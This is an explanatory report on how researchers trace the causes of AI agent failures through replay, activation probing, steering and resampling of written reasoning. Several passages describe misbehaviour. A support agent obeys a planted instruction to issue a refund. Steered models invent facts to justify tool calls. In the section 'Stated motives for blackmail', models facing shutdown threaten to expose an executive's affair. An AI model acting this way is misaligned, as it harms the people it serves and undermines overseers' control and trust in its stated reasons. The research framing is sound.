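In the refund example, one token stood for one action. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) shows the problem that arises when the same token stands for different actions in different prompts. An agent in a text game meets a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. We ask what it would have done if it had met a lion, in a scene where option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the same noise makes the token "2" more likely, which biases the prediction towards recklessness even though the agent was cautious with the bear. The support agent would have the same problem if the changed prompt listed its options in a different order.

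The method adds a variable for what an action means in its situation, such as cautious or courageous. It first classifies the action the agent took and infers the noise behind that meaning. It then works out which meaning is likely in the changed situation and gives more weight to the actions that fit it. The method needs only samples from the model, but many of them.

Pona and colleagues altered the internal activations of GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, to see how short biographies it had written about men would have read if they were about women. With token-level noise, the most likely profession changed in 40% of 250 cases, compared with 4% with their method. A low rate is largely expected, because their method starts from the observed profession. The result shows that the procedure works, but not that profession was the right thing to keep constant. Someone has to choose the categories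 or let another model propose them. For the refund, "generous or strict" and "followed the policy or not" could give different answers about the same run.

### Replaying a whole run

An agent's run contains many of these samples, with tool results in between. Developers usually want to know which step led to the outcome. They can test this with replay, which takes the run back to a chosen step, changes something there, and lets the agent continue.

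*Causal Agent Replay* lets the developer rerun a step without changing anything, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation, or use another model from that step on. Because the continuation is random, the method runs it many times and compares the share of bad outcomes with what actually happened.

Take the support agent that received a planted instruction to issue a full refund, and suppose that it obeys such instructions 60% of the time. Letting it redo each step would give results like these:

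| Step redone | Reruns that end in the refund |
|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60% |
| 2. Decide what to do | 60% |
| 3. Call the refund tool | 100% |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% |

Step 1 appears to matter as much as step 2, but only because redoing step 1 also means redoing every later step, including the decision. *Causal Agent Replay* therefore attributes the outcome to the last step that still makes a statistically clear difference when redone, here step 2, and calls it the point of commitment.

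This rule finds the last point at which chance could have prevented the failure, which isn't always the cause. If the agent obeyed planted instructions every time, all four rows would read 100% and no step would stand out, so the developer would have to edit the customer's message to see its effect. And if the agent reconsidered at step 3 in 5% of reruns, the developer would probably miss this in a small experiment and blame step 2, but would detect it in a large one and blame step 3.

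Suppose a run fails only if two steps both go wrong, and each goes wrong 30% of the time. After a failed run, redoing the first step, and so also the second, lowers the probability of failure from 1 to 0.09. Redoing only the second lowers it to 0.3. The two reductions, 0.91 and 0.7, add up to more than the whole effect, which is 0.91. *Causal Agent Replay* divides the effect between the steps with the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It starts with every step free to vary, fixes the steps one by one at what actually happened, and records how much each adds to the probability of failure. Whichever step is fixed first raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, and the other raises it from 0.3 to 1. Averaged over both orders, each step gets 0.455, so the shares add up to 0.91. The degrees of responsibility that Chockler and Halpern assign don't add up to the whole effect in this way.

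On an artificial model with this structure, the method estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third. It also found the decisive step in a second artificial model. These tests show that the calculations recover a known answer, but they involved no real agent failures. The method also doesn't cover tools with real side effects, such as an $80 payment, because a developer can't undo the payment to try again.

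*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to more than 3,000 problems in arithmetic, programming, web search and medical research. For each step of a failed run, a language model writes up to three corrected versions, and the step counts as responsible if any of them turns the failure into a success. This repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%). But the study checked outcomes by running code only for the programming problems. For the other three types, which account for 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded.

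The test also shows only whether *some* replacement would have worked, which is the same problem as in the example of Bob and the bomb's secret code. A correction that supplies the right answer can make a failed run succeed even if the agent acted reasonably at that step.

### What a repair shows

A rerun may also succeed by luck. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, control for this by rerunning the agent's original action as a placebo. They built a simulated back office for an online shop and collected 62 runs in which an agent had failed in a way it usually repeated. A second model reads the whole transcript, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The program restores the shop to its state before that step, carries out the new action, and lets the original agent continue five times. It then does the same with the original action. The score is the difference between the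 two success rates.

When the program ran the placebo, picking a step at random and repeating the agent's own action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. A worthless diagnosis would have looked partly successful if this rate had not been subtracted.

Of the 13 models, Grok 4.7 did best, raising the success rate by 51.3 points, and the worst raised it by 32.3. None of the differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These are the most recent figures in this report for models that diagnose a failure by reading its transcript. The accuracy of about 14% on the Who&When benchmark dates from 2025 and instead measures how often a model names the same step as a label. A model can match labels without diagnosing the failure, since Canale and Soulis cite a 2026 analysis by Naagarajan and Streif in which always naming the last step was correct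 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. In *ReplayRCA*, forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to choose the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

Canale and Soulis stress that even a successful repair doesn't identify the origin of a failure. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the amount can rescue the run. In one of their cases, a customer should have received a particular email. Most models corrected the email at step 43, which worked in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five with the placebo. Two others made the agent look up an order at step 34, which worked in three of five, compared with none with the placebo. Either repair can help the agent succeed, but anyone asking why it failed still has to decide which of the two steps they mean.

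### Why not just read the transcript?

Replay takes a lot of compute, and most explanations of agent failures still come from a person or a model that reads finished transcripts. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading transcripts can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want anyone who blames a failure on part of an agent's history to restore the agent's state, change only that part, and run the agent again, or else to use an estimator validated this way. Some existing methods define the decisive step as the one whose correction would have changed the outcome, but then use a model to predict the correction's effect instead of making the correction and running the agent.

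Their first example shows how easily a count can mislead. In a collection of attacks on agents, 84.6% of the tasks delivered their attacks through the responses of online services, and 84.9% of the successful attacks arrived that way. The second figure is so close to the first that it is not evidence that agents trust such responses too much. After adjustment for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, there was no clear difference between service responses and local files.

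A counterfactual test can mislead if it starts from an incomplete saved state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each several times. The restored copies of each state always behaved identically, but they departed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the stream of random numbers, and once the researchers restored it, every copy matched the original run. An investigator who compared the copies only with one another would have missed the error.

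It is unclear how much this matters for real agents, because a fixed program made the choices in this test, not a language model, and the final result was the same in every case. Still, none of the earlier papers that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed, including *Causal Agent Replay*, reports how often restored runs match the originals. Canale and Soulis do check that every recorded tool result is reproduced exactly before they intervene, which is easier in a simulated shop than in a real one.

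### From a shift in probability to a verdict on one run

Suppose a careful replay shows that deleting the limit lowers the probability of a refund from 0.6 to 0.4. This is good evidence that the limit affects requests like this one. But the probability that the agent would not have issued this particular refund without the limit could still be anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

A shift of zero doesn't rule out causation. Every rerun of the rule-first agent without the limit ends in a refund, because the agent then follows its habit, yet the limit was an actual cause by Halpern's definition. An ordinary rerun doesn't reveal this because it doesn't hold the habit's approval step at its value in the original run.

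Probabilistic Causal Impact, the method in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, tries to combine probabilities with Halpern's witnesses. Its main example is a bank that checks the credit of 90% of men and 20% of women and rejects everyone it doesn't check. Men who pass the check get a loan, as do 5% of men who fail it. Women who pass get one 90% of the time. Alice has bad credit, but the bank rejects her without checking it. The question is whether she was rejected because of her gender or her credit.

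| Change | Chance of a loan, nothing held fixed | Chance of a loan, holding fixed that she failed no check |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is a man | 0.045 | 0.90 |
| Alice has good credit | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The first column is what a simple rerun would measure, and it makes credit look more important, although the bank never looked at it. As a man, Alice would probably have been checked and would then have failed. Holding fixed the fact that she failed no check removes this second obstacle, and her gender becomes by far the more important factor. (Shared noise would correct part of the error by itself. With the same random draw and the same gender, the bank still wouldn't have checked her, so better credit would have made no difference. But the figure for gender would remain tiny.)

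Halpern's definition tests whether any witness reveals that the outcome depends on the cause. Probabilistic Causal Impact measures how often this happens. It repeatedly picks some candidate causes to change and some other variables to hold at their actual values. Each time, it checks whether the outcome changes when the causes change, and whether it stays the same when they keep their actual values. The results are averaged to give each candidate a score. In the rule-first agent, if we change only the limit and hold the habit's approval step at its actual value in half of the trials, the refund fails in that half. If the rule and the habit had operated at the same time, the refund would fail in none of the trials.

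An average can also give less weight to unlikely circumstances. Suppose someone drops a lit match two hundred feet from a petrol station, it sets fire to a passing squirrel's tail, and the squirrel runs to the pumps and starts a fire there. By Halpern's definition, dropping the match caused that fire just as fully as if the person had dropped it beside a pump. With suitable weights, an averaged score for dropping the match can be lower in the squirrel case.

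Under certain conditions, the score is above zero exactly when there is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. Sampling also scales better than an exhaustive search. In one benchmark, the exact search ran out of time at 17 variables, while the new method could handle at least 73 within an hour. At 89 variables, it identified the right causes 85% of the time. But it can miss a cause that only a rare witness would reveal. The analyst also chooses the weights, so two analysts could rank the same causes differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

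The published tests cover loans, an epidemic and house prices, among other things, but no language-model agent. The method needs a complete probabilistic model of the process, from which it can sample any combination of changes. Replay could partly take the place of such a model, because a developer can hold a tool's result or an earlier message at its recorded value while she changes something else. She can't do this with the rule-first agent's two approval steps if they happen inside the language model and don't appear in the transcript.

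## Is the action settled before the model writes out its alternatives?

Like the rule-first agent's approval steps, the choice may happen inside the language model and not appear in the transcript. A support agent with a deliberation log lists its options before it calls the refund tool, but the model may have already settled on the refund before it wrote the first option. The list might then be a commentary on the choice rather than a cause of it, even though it comes before the tool call.

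Researchers look for early choices in a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes at each token on the way to the next one. They train a small classifier, called a probe, in four steps:

1. Run the model on many requests and save the activations at one fixed point, such as the last token before the reasoning starts.
2. Label each run with what the model eventually did.
3. Train the probe to predict the label from the saved numbers.
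4. Test it on runs that it has not seen.

If the probe does well, the activations contain information about the coming choice, but the model might not use it. Steering tests whether it does. The researchers average the activations of the runs that ended one way, subtract the average of the runs that ended the other way, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations in new runs. If the choice changes, this direction in the activations affects it. Steering is an intervention in Halpern and Pearl's sense, though it changes thousands of numbers at once and nobody fully understands what they represent.

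### Predicting a tool call before the reasoning starts

In *Therefore I am. I Think* (April 2026), Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues applied both methods to the simple choice of whether to call a tool. They probed and steered two reasoning models that anyone can download, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B ("B" means billion parameters). They probed a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, but did not steer it because its architecture would need a different technique.

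The requests came from two benchmarks. In When2Call, the right response may be to call a tool, answer directly, ask for missing information or say that no tool fits. The other benchmark, built from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), mixes simple requests that an available tool can handle with requests that none of them can.

The study scores probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random run that ended in a tool call above a random one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before the two main models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.9 in the fourth. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, but they were back near 1 by the end. The choice the probes predicted before the reasoning matched the one they predicted after it more than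 80% of the time. In the other runs, either the early probe was wrong or the model changed its choice while it reasoned, and these scores don't distinguish the two cases.

The early scores are also hard to interpret without knowing how well the requests alone predict the choices. Half of the requests in the BFCL design match no tool, so a probe could do well just by detecting the mismatch. Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report how well a classifier would have done with only the text of the request. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) trains its probe to predict whether a tool is *needed*, then starts the model's response with a sentence such as "I need to use a tool for this question." Adding that sentence would be unnecessary if the model always acted on the information the probe reads. So a model can have information about the situation before it reasons, without that information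 determining what it will do.

### Changing the choice by steering

Esakkiraja and colleagues steered each model on 100 new examples per benchmark and direction. These are the shares of choices that flipped at the strongest setting:

| Model and benchmark | Pushed towards a tool call | Pushed away from one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 62% | 49% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 21% | 11% |
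| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 79% | 58% |

For the 49% figure, a second table in the paper gives 45 flips out of 100. As a control, the researchers steered with a vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task. This vector flipped no choices, so the other flips were not just the result of disturbing the model.

The written reasoning usually supported the action that the steering favored. In one example, a user says "play baby Shark" and the only available tool sets the volume. Without steering, Qwen3-4B writes in its reasoning that it has no way to play music, and it tells the user so. With steering, it writes about the same mismatch but concludes that the volume function must be the way to play the song, and it sets the volume to 100.

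Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the steered responses into categories. They agreed on the category for 161 of the flips towards a tool call. In 108 of these, the steered model had invented a fact, a default value or a wish of the user's to support the call. In another 48, it had acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it on weak grounds, as with the song. They also agreed on 88 of the flips away from a tool call, and in 61 of these the reasoning mainly hedged or wavered. For example, when a user asked for a unisex salon in Pleasanton, the steered model expressed doubt about whether it also needed the name of the state, wrote almost three times as much as it had before steering, and asked the user for more details.

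The researchers knew what had changed the choice because they had added it themselves, but the text gave a different reason. Judging a log by whether its reason fits its action is therefore unreliable. The support agent's line about the $100 limit could leave out a hidden influence in the same way.

The steering result is weaker evidence that the choice was final before the reasoning began. The steering vector came from activations at that early point, but the researchers added it while the model read the prompt and at every token it wrote afterwards, so it also acted on the reasoning and the tool call. Steering also changed more of Qwen3-4B's choices when the model reasoned than when it answered directly (62% against 29% when steering towards a tool call on When2Call). If the reasoning had no effect, I would expect similar figures. Steering may have changed the action by changing the reasoning,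 or the longer text may just have given the vector more tokens to act on.

Steering did not change every decision. When a user asked for an application's name and version, the steered model began by writing that it needed a weather function, which was not on its list of tools. It then went through the list, found nothing suitable and declined, as it had without steering. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that when steering fails to change a decision, the written reasoning may have little effect on it. But the model checked the list in writing before it dropped the idea of a weather function, so the reasoning may equally have counteracted the steering.

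### Choices that form during the reasoning

*Committed Before Reasoning* (July 2026) takes as established that activations encode answers before the reasoning starts. This seems right for some tasks. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) probed five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four kinds of yes-or-no question. Their probes of activations from just before the reasoning scored at least 0.98 on spotting anachronisms and on judging social behaviour, but only 0.69 to 0.88 on logical deduction. Reasoning also helped most on logical deduction, where it raised the larger Gemma model's accuracy from 65.4% to 89.6%, compared with a gain of less than half a point on anachronisms.

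Steering also flipped answers in these models, and one of them wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player to support its new answer. The control was weaker than the one for tool calls, because random vectors of the same size also flipped many answers, often approaching the 50% expected from guessing. The steering vector always flipped more. In a separate reasoning model, neither kind of vector flipped many answers.

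The clearest evidence of a late choice comes from Mendi and Bent (2026), in *Why2Speak*. Their agent follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. They compared each probe with a classifier that saw only the words of the conversation, a comparison the tool-calling study lacked. For Qwen3-8B, the probe scored 0.664 before the reasoning began and the classifier scored 0.631, a difference well within the margin of error. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three-quarters of the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

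A probe can miss a choice that the model stores in a form the probe can't read. Mendi and Bent partly address this by training a version of the model to decide without reasoning. A probe at the same point in that version's prompt scored 0.997, so the method does find an early choice when there is one. The reasoning model did hold information about the situation early on. Before it reasoned, a probe could identify which of five kinds of help the conversation called for, such as a correction or a definition, about half the time. The early information became harder to read as the reasoning went on.

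The evidence that the choice is settled late comes from 196 examples of short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, early activations predicted the choice somewhat better than the words alone, but much less well than later activations.

The evidence from tool-use mistakes is more mixed. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) probed four sizes of Qwen3, from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, for two mistakes: calling a tool when none applies (over-calling) and not calling one the task requires. They scored the probes by average precision, which falls when a probe raises many false alarms. For Qwen3-4B, the over-calling probe scored 0.083 before the model reasoned and 0.676 at the end of its reasoning, and they conclude that the model forms this decision while it reasons. Missed calls were easier to predict early, with scores of 0.831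 before the reasoning and 0.948 after.

But average precision tends to be low for rare mistakes, and over-calling was rare once the model reasoned. The early probe for over-calling already had an AUC between 0.93 and 0.99 in the three other sizes, and in the 8-billion model the AUC fell to 0.74 by the end of the reasoning. So the case for a late decision is convincing only for Qwen3-4B. Ke and colleagues also left out every prompt on which the model made the mistake in some of eight attempts but not in others, and the reasoning was most likely to matter on those prompts.

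An agent can also settle on an action partway through its reasoning. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a small maze with a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose one of four directions. The probability of the move it eventually made rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the text announced a decision, the preference had nearly always settled first, by a median of 523 tokens.

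This agent's choice stayed open through the first half of its reasoning and was settled before much of the second half. If the support agent works like this, it matters where in its text the three options appear, because a list that the model writes as a summary just before the tool call is more likely to come after the choice is settled.

### Reading the next word instead of the decision

A probe that predicts an answer while the model reasons may be detecting the words the model is about to write, rather than a decision it has already made. Just before a model writes "store credit", its activations must contain the information needed to produce those words, so a probe at that point might detect store credit even if the agent goes on to grant a refund.

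In November 2026, Han, Kim and Jeon tested this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using artificial puzzles with several candidate answers. They took runs in which the model named a wrong candidate before the right one but ended with the right one. They trained two probes on the same activations, taken at the token just before the wrong candidate's name, one to predict the candidate the model would name next and the other to predict its final answer.

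| Model | Next candidate named (baseline) | Final answer (baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | .966 (.234) | .221 (.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | .867 (.244) | .240 (.192) |

The figures are shares of correct predictions, and the baselines are what guessing would achieve. The activations revealed almost perfectly which name was coming but almost nothing about the final answer. When the model was writing its conclusion, the probe still could not predict the final answer 16 tokens before its name appeared, but it was right 85.7% of the time one token before.

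To check that the second probe could detect a trace of the right answer, Han and colleagues added an artificial one to the activations. With the trace at a tenth of full strength, the probe's accuracy on Qwen3.5-4B rose from .221 to .317. The probe could still have missed a weaker trace or one in another form.

They also found the opposite result on multiple-choice exam questions, using a different model (Qwen3-8B) and a probe that could draw on all the preceding text. Predictions of the final answer beat their baseline by 63 percentage points, compared with 23 for predictions of the next option named. Even before the model had mentioned any option, predictions of the final answer were 40 points above the baseline. When the model was wrong, the probe usually predicted its wrong answer, so it was not merely detecting which option was correct. The two experiments differ in the model, the task,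 the points examined and the type of probe. They tried to find out which difference mattered, but couldn't because some of the probes didn't learn their task.

Neither experiment shows what causes the final answer. Han and colleagues planned a steering test, but steering changed none of 400 answers in a preliminary check at the point where the model writes its answer, so they drew no conclusion. In a later exploratory test, they replaced the activations before one candidate's name with those from before another's. The model then named the other candidate 70% of the time, yet its final answer almost never changed. This is only suggestive evidence that the option a model is about to discuss can be separate from the one it will choose, because copying all the activations at that point was bound to affect the next word.

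The objection applies less to the probe that predicts a tool call before the reasoning starts. At that point Qwen3-4B is about to write something like "The user said", so the probe isn't reading the next word. The near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning are more doubtful, since the model has often stated its choice by then or is about to act on it. Okcu and colleagues found the same rise in the maze when they counted only points before the model had named a move as its decision. That rules out simple repetition, though some of those points must have come just before the model first named the move.

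### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

A developer can also make the agent act before it explains. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared this order with the reverse in a model that gives driving commands from camera images and in one that controls a robot arm.

| Order | Driving commands (F1 score out of 100) | Robot arm (tasks completed) |
|---|---|---|
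| No written reasoning | 73.49 | 62.0% |
| Reason, then act | 72.14 | 67.1% |
| Act, then explain | 74.50 | 69.2% |

Acting first did best in both. Reasoning still strongly affected the action when it came first. When Lin and colleagues swapped in false reasoning, the driving score fell from 72.14 to 11.84. Reasoning first slightly lowered this model's score, but it raised the score of a weaker version from 63.73 to 68.89.

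The models in the table learned different orders in training, so the order at the moment of action may not explain the whole difference. Lin and colleagues therefore also tested two general video models, changing only whether the prompt asked for the answer or the explanation first. Both models scored 1 to 4 percentage points higher on each of the three benchmarks when they answered first.

An explanation the model writes after acting is a retrospective log, even if it comes only a second later and the scaffold prints it above the action. FINOS asks for reasoning before each tool call, and these results mean that this requirement can reduce accuracy. Mendi and Bent found a similar loss, since their best policy for when to speak used no written reasoning.

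The models that these seven studies probed or steered have at most about 20 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026. Probing and steering require access to a model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders. Mendi and Bent included GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, but they could only compare these models' decisions with and without reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* cites a 2025 study in which Claude picked a rhyme before writing the line that led up to it, so planning ahead is not limited to small models. But we can't tell from results on Qwen3-4B whether a larger model would settle more questions before it reasons, because it finds them easier, or would make better use of its reasoning.

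### An early leaning may still need the text

Suppose that a probe on the support agent predicts the refund before the model has written anything, and that steering against the refund prevents it. The list of options could still have been a cause. Let E be 1 if the activations lean towards a refund at the start, T be 1 if the written deliberation favours a refund, and A be 1 if the agent pays. Let P be 1 if the deliberation turns up a problem, such as an earlier refund for the same order. Here are three possible agents:

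```
Idle text:      T = E                A = E
Carrying text:  T = E                A = T
Checking text:  T = E and not P      A = T
```

When there is no problem with the order, E, T and A match one another in each of the three agents. In all three, a probe that reads E therefore predicts the action perfectly, and steering that sets E to 0 stops the refund. But the text is a but-for cause of the refund only in the second and third agents. In the second, the leaning causes the refund through the text, much as Suzy's throw shatters the bottle by making her rock hit it. In the third, the text can also overturn the leaning, and testing a probe would not reveal this if none of the test requests involved a problem with the order.

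Deleting the text doesn't reliably tell the agents apart either, because a model might act on its deliberation when it has written one and fall back on its early leaning when it hasn't. The leaning is then a backup, so the agent still gives the refund after the deletion, just as the bottle still shatters without Suzy. Something like this seems to happen on Cox and colleagues' anachronism questions. The five models they tested mostly kept their answers when the reasoning was missing, but changed more than half of them when the reasoning argued for the opposite answer.

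An early leaning is quite likely in the refund case, because comparing $80 with $100 takes no deliberation. To learn whether the written options and reason had any further effect, an investigator has to change the text (T) while keeping E fixed by leaving the request alone.

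## Does changing what the model wrote change what it does?

Suppose the support agent writes "the amount is under the $100 limit" in its deliberation and then calls the refund tool. An investigator can delete or replace that sentence and let the model rewrite everything after it. The request and everything the model wrote earlier stay the same. As with replay, she runs the model many times with the sentence and many times without it, and compares how often the agent issues the refund.

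One version of the test saves compute by cutting the model off right after the edit and making it name its action immediately. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can mislead. If a model always reaches a crucial step late in its reasoning, it will answer badly whenever we interrupt it before that step, so the earlier sentences that led to the step will seem to have no effect.

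### Measuring the effect of a sentence

Bogdan and colleagues therefore let the model finish. They measure the importance of a sentence S in four steps:

1. Run the model 100 times from the point just after S and record the final answers.
2. Run it 100 times from the point just before S, so that it writes a new sentence T in that place.
3. Keep only the runs from step 2 in which T differs from S in meaning, as judged by a separate model that compares sentences.
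4. Compare the answers from step 1 with those from the runs kept in step 3.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

importance(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | T ≉ S) ‖ p(A)] = Σₐ p′(a) log [p′(a) / p(a)]

Here A is the answer with S in place, A′ is the answer without it, and p(a) and p′(a) are the shares of runs with and without S that end in answer a. If the agent pays in 90% of runs with the sentence about the limit and 60% without it, the sentence's importance is 0.31. If it still pays in 88% of runs without the sentence, the importance is 0.002. The importance is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made an answer more or less likely.

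Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 solutions that a 14-billion-parameter model wrote for ten hard maths problems. Sentences in which the model set out a plan, or expressed doubt and turned back, mattered more than sentences in which it recalled a fact or did a calculation. When they made the model answer immediately, calculations had the largest effect. A calculation may be essential and still score low on their measure, because once the model has a plan, it will do the calculation anyway.

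### When the model writes the idea again

The same thing can happen with a stated reason. If the investigator deletes the line about the $100 limit, the model may restate the idea two sentences later by writing "$80 is within policy", and the refund rate will hardly change.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) deal with this by resampling repeatedly. After replacing a sentence, they search the new continuation for the sentence closest in meaning to the original. If it is similar enough, they resample again from there. They call the number of rounds the idea survives the original sentence's resilience.

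They then measure what happens when the idea stays away. Their "counterfactual++" importance uses only the runs in which nothing similar to S appears from its position i onwards:

importance++(S) = D_KL[p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ S for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A)]

Each Tⱼ is a sentence in the new continuation. The rest of the formula is the same as before.

### Stated motives for blackmail

Macar and colleagues tried both measures on a scenario adapted from Lynch and colleagues. A model plays Alex, an AI agent with access to a consulting firm's email. Alex learns from the emails that the firm will wipe it at 5 pm, a few minutes away, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive in charge of the wipe, is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him.

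The experiment used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that led to blackmail and generated 100 continuations for every sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six types, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

Sentences that seem to state a motive, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience of any type, disappearing after about one to four rounds. Their counterfactual++ importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003, and inserting more of them hardly changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that planned an action, such as emailing Kyle a threat, mattered more. The simpler measure from *Thought Anchors* had given all the types similar scores.

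Macar and colleagues suggest that the sentences about survival are rationalisations written after the fact, though they call this a null finding and not definitive evidence about self-preservation. I think the caution is right, because the emails in every run include the threat that the model will be wiped. A model could act on that threat without writing that it wants to survive. We would have to edit the emails to find out whether the threat causes the blackmail.

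The result for plans has a different weakness. Counterfactual++ importance selects runs by what the model wrote later, and a run that never mentions a plan to blackmail anyone is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever made the model drop the idea. This could exaggerate the importance of plans. It could also exaggerate the importance of self-preservation, since models that accept the shutdown probably write less about survival. Self-preservation scored near zero despite this possible bias, which makes that score more convincing. Even if a plan to blackmail Kyle does cause the blackmail, it explains little, much like the call to the refund tool, because we would still want to know why the model made that plan.

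### Sentences the model would not have written

*Thought Branches* also tests what happens when researchers add text. Macar and colleagues call an edit "on-policy" if the model could plausibly have written it at that point, and "off-policy" if not. To make on-policy edits, they sampled many possible next sentences from the model and kept those with the meaning they wanted. The off-policy edits were sentences written by people, by other models, and by the same model in another context.

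The inserted sentences introduced an alternative, a consequence, a doubt, an ethical concern, or an instruction for the model to pause or question its approach. Off-policy sentences had little effect on how often the models chose blackmail or, in a related scenario, whistleblowing. On-policy sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour.

In the blackmail scenario, 64.7% of the handwritten sentences changed the model's plan in the text that immediately followed, compared with 67.4% of the on-policy sentences. But the new plan wasn't always better. After "But wait, is this really the right approach?", one model stopped thinking about Kyle's passcode and considered telling his colleagues about the affair. The models may also have gone back to their earlier plans later in the text.

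We can't conclude much from these results about the rejected options in our log. A sentence like "Let me consider a different approach" doesn't specify an approach, whereas our log includes a specific option, store credit. Handwritten text can have a large effect when it is more specific. In a maze experiment, Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second-favourite move was the correct one. The model switched to that move every time if it had given its eventual choice a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time even if that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preferred move in only 9.6% of cases. However, the researchers made the model choose immediately, so it had no chance to reconsider.

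The effect also depends on how much of the text we change. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) asked two small Qwen models to archive unlocked files without touching locked ones. They wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked, and let the model reason about each. Neither model moved the locked file when it kept the reasoning it had written for that history. When the researchers replaced that reasoning with what the model had written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

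But when Mouseli and Moayedi changed only the sentences about the lock and left the rest of the reasoning alone, the model's decision to move the file changed in just one pair. An investigator who tried only this smaller edit would have concluded that the reasoning had almost no effect. The more likely explanation is that the model followed the plan in the rest of the text. (The larger edit can fail too. In a harder version, where the lock had changed since the start, swapping the reasoning had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.)

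Training can also help a model resist a bad argument that someone else inserted, while it still benefits from its own reasoning. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) tested an agent on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, and inserted a plausible argument for the wrong action. The original model followed the argument 81.75% of the time. After training in comparing good and bad actions, it did so 28.25% of the time. Without its own reasoning, the trained model's accuracy fell from 86.50% to 80.75%.

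### Project Ariadne

Researchers often use this kind of test to measure whether an explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches the process that produced the behaviour. Khanzadeh (2026), in *Project Ariadne*, applies it to what the paper calls agents, although the experiments consist of answering questions and the paper describes no tool calls. The method has four steps:

1. An agent based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answers a question and writes out its reasoning.
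2. The method replaces the first reasoning step with one that contradicts it.
3. The agent writes the remaining steps and the answer again.
4. Another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rates how similar the new answer a* is to the original answer a, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The faithfulness score is φ = 1 − S(a, a*), where S is the similarity between the answers a and a*. Khanzadeh counts a violation when the contradiction is strong enough and the similarity is still above a set threshold.

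| Type of question | Mean faithfulness score | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.062 | 92% |
| Science | 0.030 | 96% |
| Maths | 0.329 | 20% |

In the paper's main example, the agent had to start from the premise that humans are not changing the climate. Its final answer about global warming was nearly the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97. Khanzadeh concludes that the agent uses its reasoning as "a *post-hoc justification layer*" and that its answer comes from what it learned in training.

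The experiment shows that the original first step was not a but-for cause of the answer in such cases, but the step may still have helped produce it. GPT-4o was surely trained on a lot of text about climate change, so it can fall back on memory if its written reasoning goes wrong. In the original run, it might have followed the reasoning, just as the rule-first agent followed the limit, and relied on memory only after the edit. The maths results fit this explanation, because an agent can't usually recall the answer to a new calculation.

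The edit was also off-policy, since the agent would be very unlikely to deny human-caused climate change on its own. We therefore learn little from its response about how it treats the steps it writes itself.

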